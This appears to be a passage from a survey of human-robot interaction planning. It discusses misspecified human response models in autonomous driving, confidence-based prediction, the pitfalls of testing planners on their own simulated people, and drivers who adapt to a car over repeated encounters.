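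*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines a related problem, in which a robot uses a wrong model of behaviour to infer someone's reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that certain small errors in the model can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also show that when the logarithm of the predicted probability of each action is a concave function of the reward's parameters, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

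The earlier headlight flash example shows how a small error can matter in a lane change. Dropping behind had a cost of 1, and the car could merge safely after a flash because only yielding drivers flashed. If 5% of non-yielding drivers also flash, the chance that a flashing driver will yield is 90%, not 100%. Watching for a flash and then merging now has an expected cost of 1.2, so the car would do better to drop behind at once. If the model sets the 5% to exactly zero, the car also can't correct the error during the encounter, because once the driver flashes, Bayes' rule gives the non-yielding type a probability of zero, and no later reaction can raise it.

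### Testing a planner on its own model

Researchers often test a planner on simulated people who follow the planner's own response model. In the lane change, $\varepsilon$ would then be 0.1, as the planner assumes, and nudging would save 1.12 compared with dropping behind. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 among real drivers, the same plan loses 0.8, but the simulation still shows a saving of 1.12.

This kind of test probably overstates the benefits of probing more than those of passive planning. A planner that probes looks for the action that its model predicts will be most revealing, so it tends to pick actions whose informativeness the model overestimates. Suppose a nudge and a tap on the brakes are equally informative, but chance variation in the data makes the nudge look more so. The planner will choose the nudge and learn less than the model predicted. A probe may also take the car into situations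 that are rare in the data. A passive planner can misread people too, but it doesn't choose actions for what they seem likely to reveal.

Hu and Fisac tested their planner this way, though it still had to handle random disturbances, changing hidden states and the approximations in its own scenario tree. The results are good evidence that those approximations work, but they don't show whether people react to a car as the game predicts.

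The cooking study has the same limitation. Ghose and colleagues used one set of task structures to train the goal predictor, to test it and to generate the simulated cook's actions. The predictor's 84% accuracy therefore measures how well it learned those structures, and its accuracy with a real cook may be quite different. In hide-and-seek, the simulated hider chose its route from the same set of strategies the seeker used to predict it.

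Sadigh and colleagues also began with simulated drivers who maximised exactly the two rewards in the planner's model. Their later test on eight people is more convincing because nothing made the participants maximise either reward.

Researchers can learn something about robustness without recruiting participants by making the simulated people differ from the planner's model. Sunberg and Kochenderfer did this by giving planners the wrong correlation between driver parameters. The simulated drivers still followed the same equations as the planners' model, so a harder test would simulate them with a different kind of model.

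### Noticing when the model does not fit

A robot can also watch for signs that its model is failing. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat $\beta$ as a hidden quantity and have the robot update its belief about it from the person's behaviour. While the person moves as predicted, high values of $\beta$ become more likely, and the robot predicts a narrow range of paths. If the person does something that is a poor choice under the model, such as walking around a spill that the robot doesn't know about, low values become more likely. The predictions then spread out, and the robot keeps a greater distance without having to know why the model failed.

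A similar idea makes the car in the running example more careful. Suppose it assigns a 30% chance that its model doesn't apply to a given driver, in which case the driver would brake half the time whether or not they were going to yield. Seeing the driver brake then raises the probability of yielding to 0.84 instead of 0.93, and the expected cost of the nudging plan is 3.94. If that chance exceeds about 32%, the car drops behind without nudging.

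One reaction gives the car little evidence about whether the model applies. If the driver brakes, the car's doubt falls from 30% to 27%, and if the driver doesn't, it rises to 34%. A robot can check its predictions against many steps of a walking person, but a driver may react only once or twice before the car has to decide.

Doubt also makes predictions vaguer without making them accurate. With 30% doubt, the car predicts that 22% of non-yielding drivers will brake after a nudge, up from its original 10%. If the true figure is 40%, the new prediction is closer but still much too low.

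A more basic obstacle to using the 2018 method for probing is its assumption, noted by Hu and Fisac, that the person ignores the robot. The method therefore can't predict how someone will react to a nudge. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) combines the method's idea with game-theoretic models, in which people do respond to the robot.

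### People who change

A model that starts out right can also become wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a driver switches between yielding and not yielding after reacting to the nudge but before the car merges. If the driver brakes, the probability that they will yield is then 0.84 instead of 0.93, and the expected cost of the nudging plan rises from 2.88 to 3.88. If the chance of a switch is above about 11%, the car should drop behind at once instead of nudging. Nudging is therefore more useful when the car can act quickly on the driver's reaction.

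Hu and Fisac's planner allows for changes like this. But in their model, the chance of a change doesn't depend on the robot's actions, so the model can represent a driver who changes their mind but not one whom the car has annoyed. They leave that effect to future work.

#### Drivers who get used to the car

People can also change how they respond from one encounter to the next. Sagheb and colleagues tested a car that used a fixed game-theoretic model of people's responses to try to slow them down. Each participant met the car on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, 12 times each. In an online version, 45 people chose whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in a simulator. They first practised alone until they could reach expert-level scores, so that any change in their responses was less likely to come from better driving skills.

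The car's influence faded over repeated encounters. Online participants passed it more often in the last encounter than in the first ($p < 0.001$), except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. People in the simulator also got further along the road by the end ($p < 0.001$). The car was trying to influence drivers rather than learn about them, but a robot that acts to learn about a person depends on the same kind of prediction of how that person will respond.

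In the running example, yielding drivers might notice that the car always backs off if they don't brake, and stop braking for a nudge. If a proportion $q$ of them still brake and nothing else changes, the nudging plan has an expected cost of $5.04 - 2.4q$. It becomes worse than dropping behind once $q$ falls below 0.43.

#### Modelling the change

Sagheb and colleagues propose a model with two layers of hidden state:

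$$h_t = \pi(x_t, z_t),$$

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(x_t, a_t, h_t, z_t, \phi_t), \qquad \phi_{t+1} = g_l(x_t, a_t, h_t, \phi_t).$$

The person's current strategy, such as defensive driving, is $z$. The rule for how the person changes strategy is $\phi$, which can also change with experience. For example, a driver might at first become defensive whenever the car merges in front, then learn to speed up instead. The robot keeps a belief over both $z$ and $\phi$ and plans with POMCPOW, so it can account for how an action now will affect the person's later responses.

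The simulated drivers followed a simple version of this idea. They normally responded to the car's move, but if it had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, they began to move first and expected the car to respond. After a crash, they went back to responding. The planner chose between the same two roles. Over 100 encounters, it slowed the drivers more and had fewer collisions than a planner with a fixed model, but the simulated drivers again followed the planner's own model. In other simulations, a method that learned a person's strategy from past encounters had to relearn it each time the person's rule changed.

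Sagheb and colleagues then tested the planner on 20 people, who met each of three cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the fixed model, another used the same model but added random noise to its actions, and the third used the evolving model. The third car slowed people down more than the others in both settings. It had fewer collisions than either of the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. Based on the reported degrees of freedom, the analysis appears to have counted 600 encounters from only 20 people as separate observations, so the p-values are probably too small.

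Participants also found the third car harder to predict, which may explain part of its success. In another study, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone whose planner had an explicit reward for keeping them unsure of its objective. In practice, the drone randomly varied how close a person had to come before it gave way. It spent less time backing up than a drone with a fixed rule, so people evidently let it pass more often. Its aim differed from that of a probing robot, which tries to reduce its own uncertainty about the person. Keeping people unsure may preserve a robot's influence, but it would be a poor way to treat a partner who was trying to help the robot learn.

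The evolving model also needs more evidence than a fixed one, because the robot must learn both how people currently respond and how their responses change. In these studies, each person met the same robot at least 25 times. A car on a public road may meet a driver only once, so it would have to learn how drivers in general adapt to cars like it, probably from the combined data of many cars.
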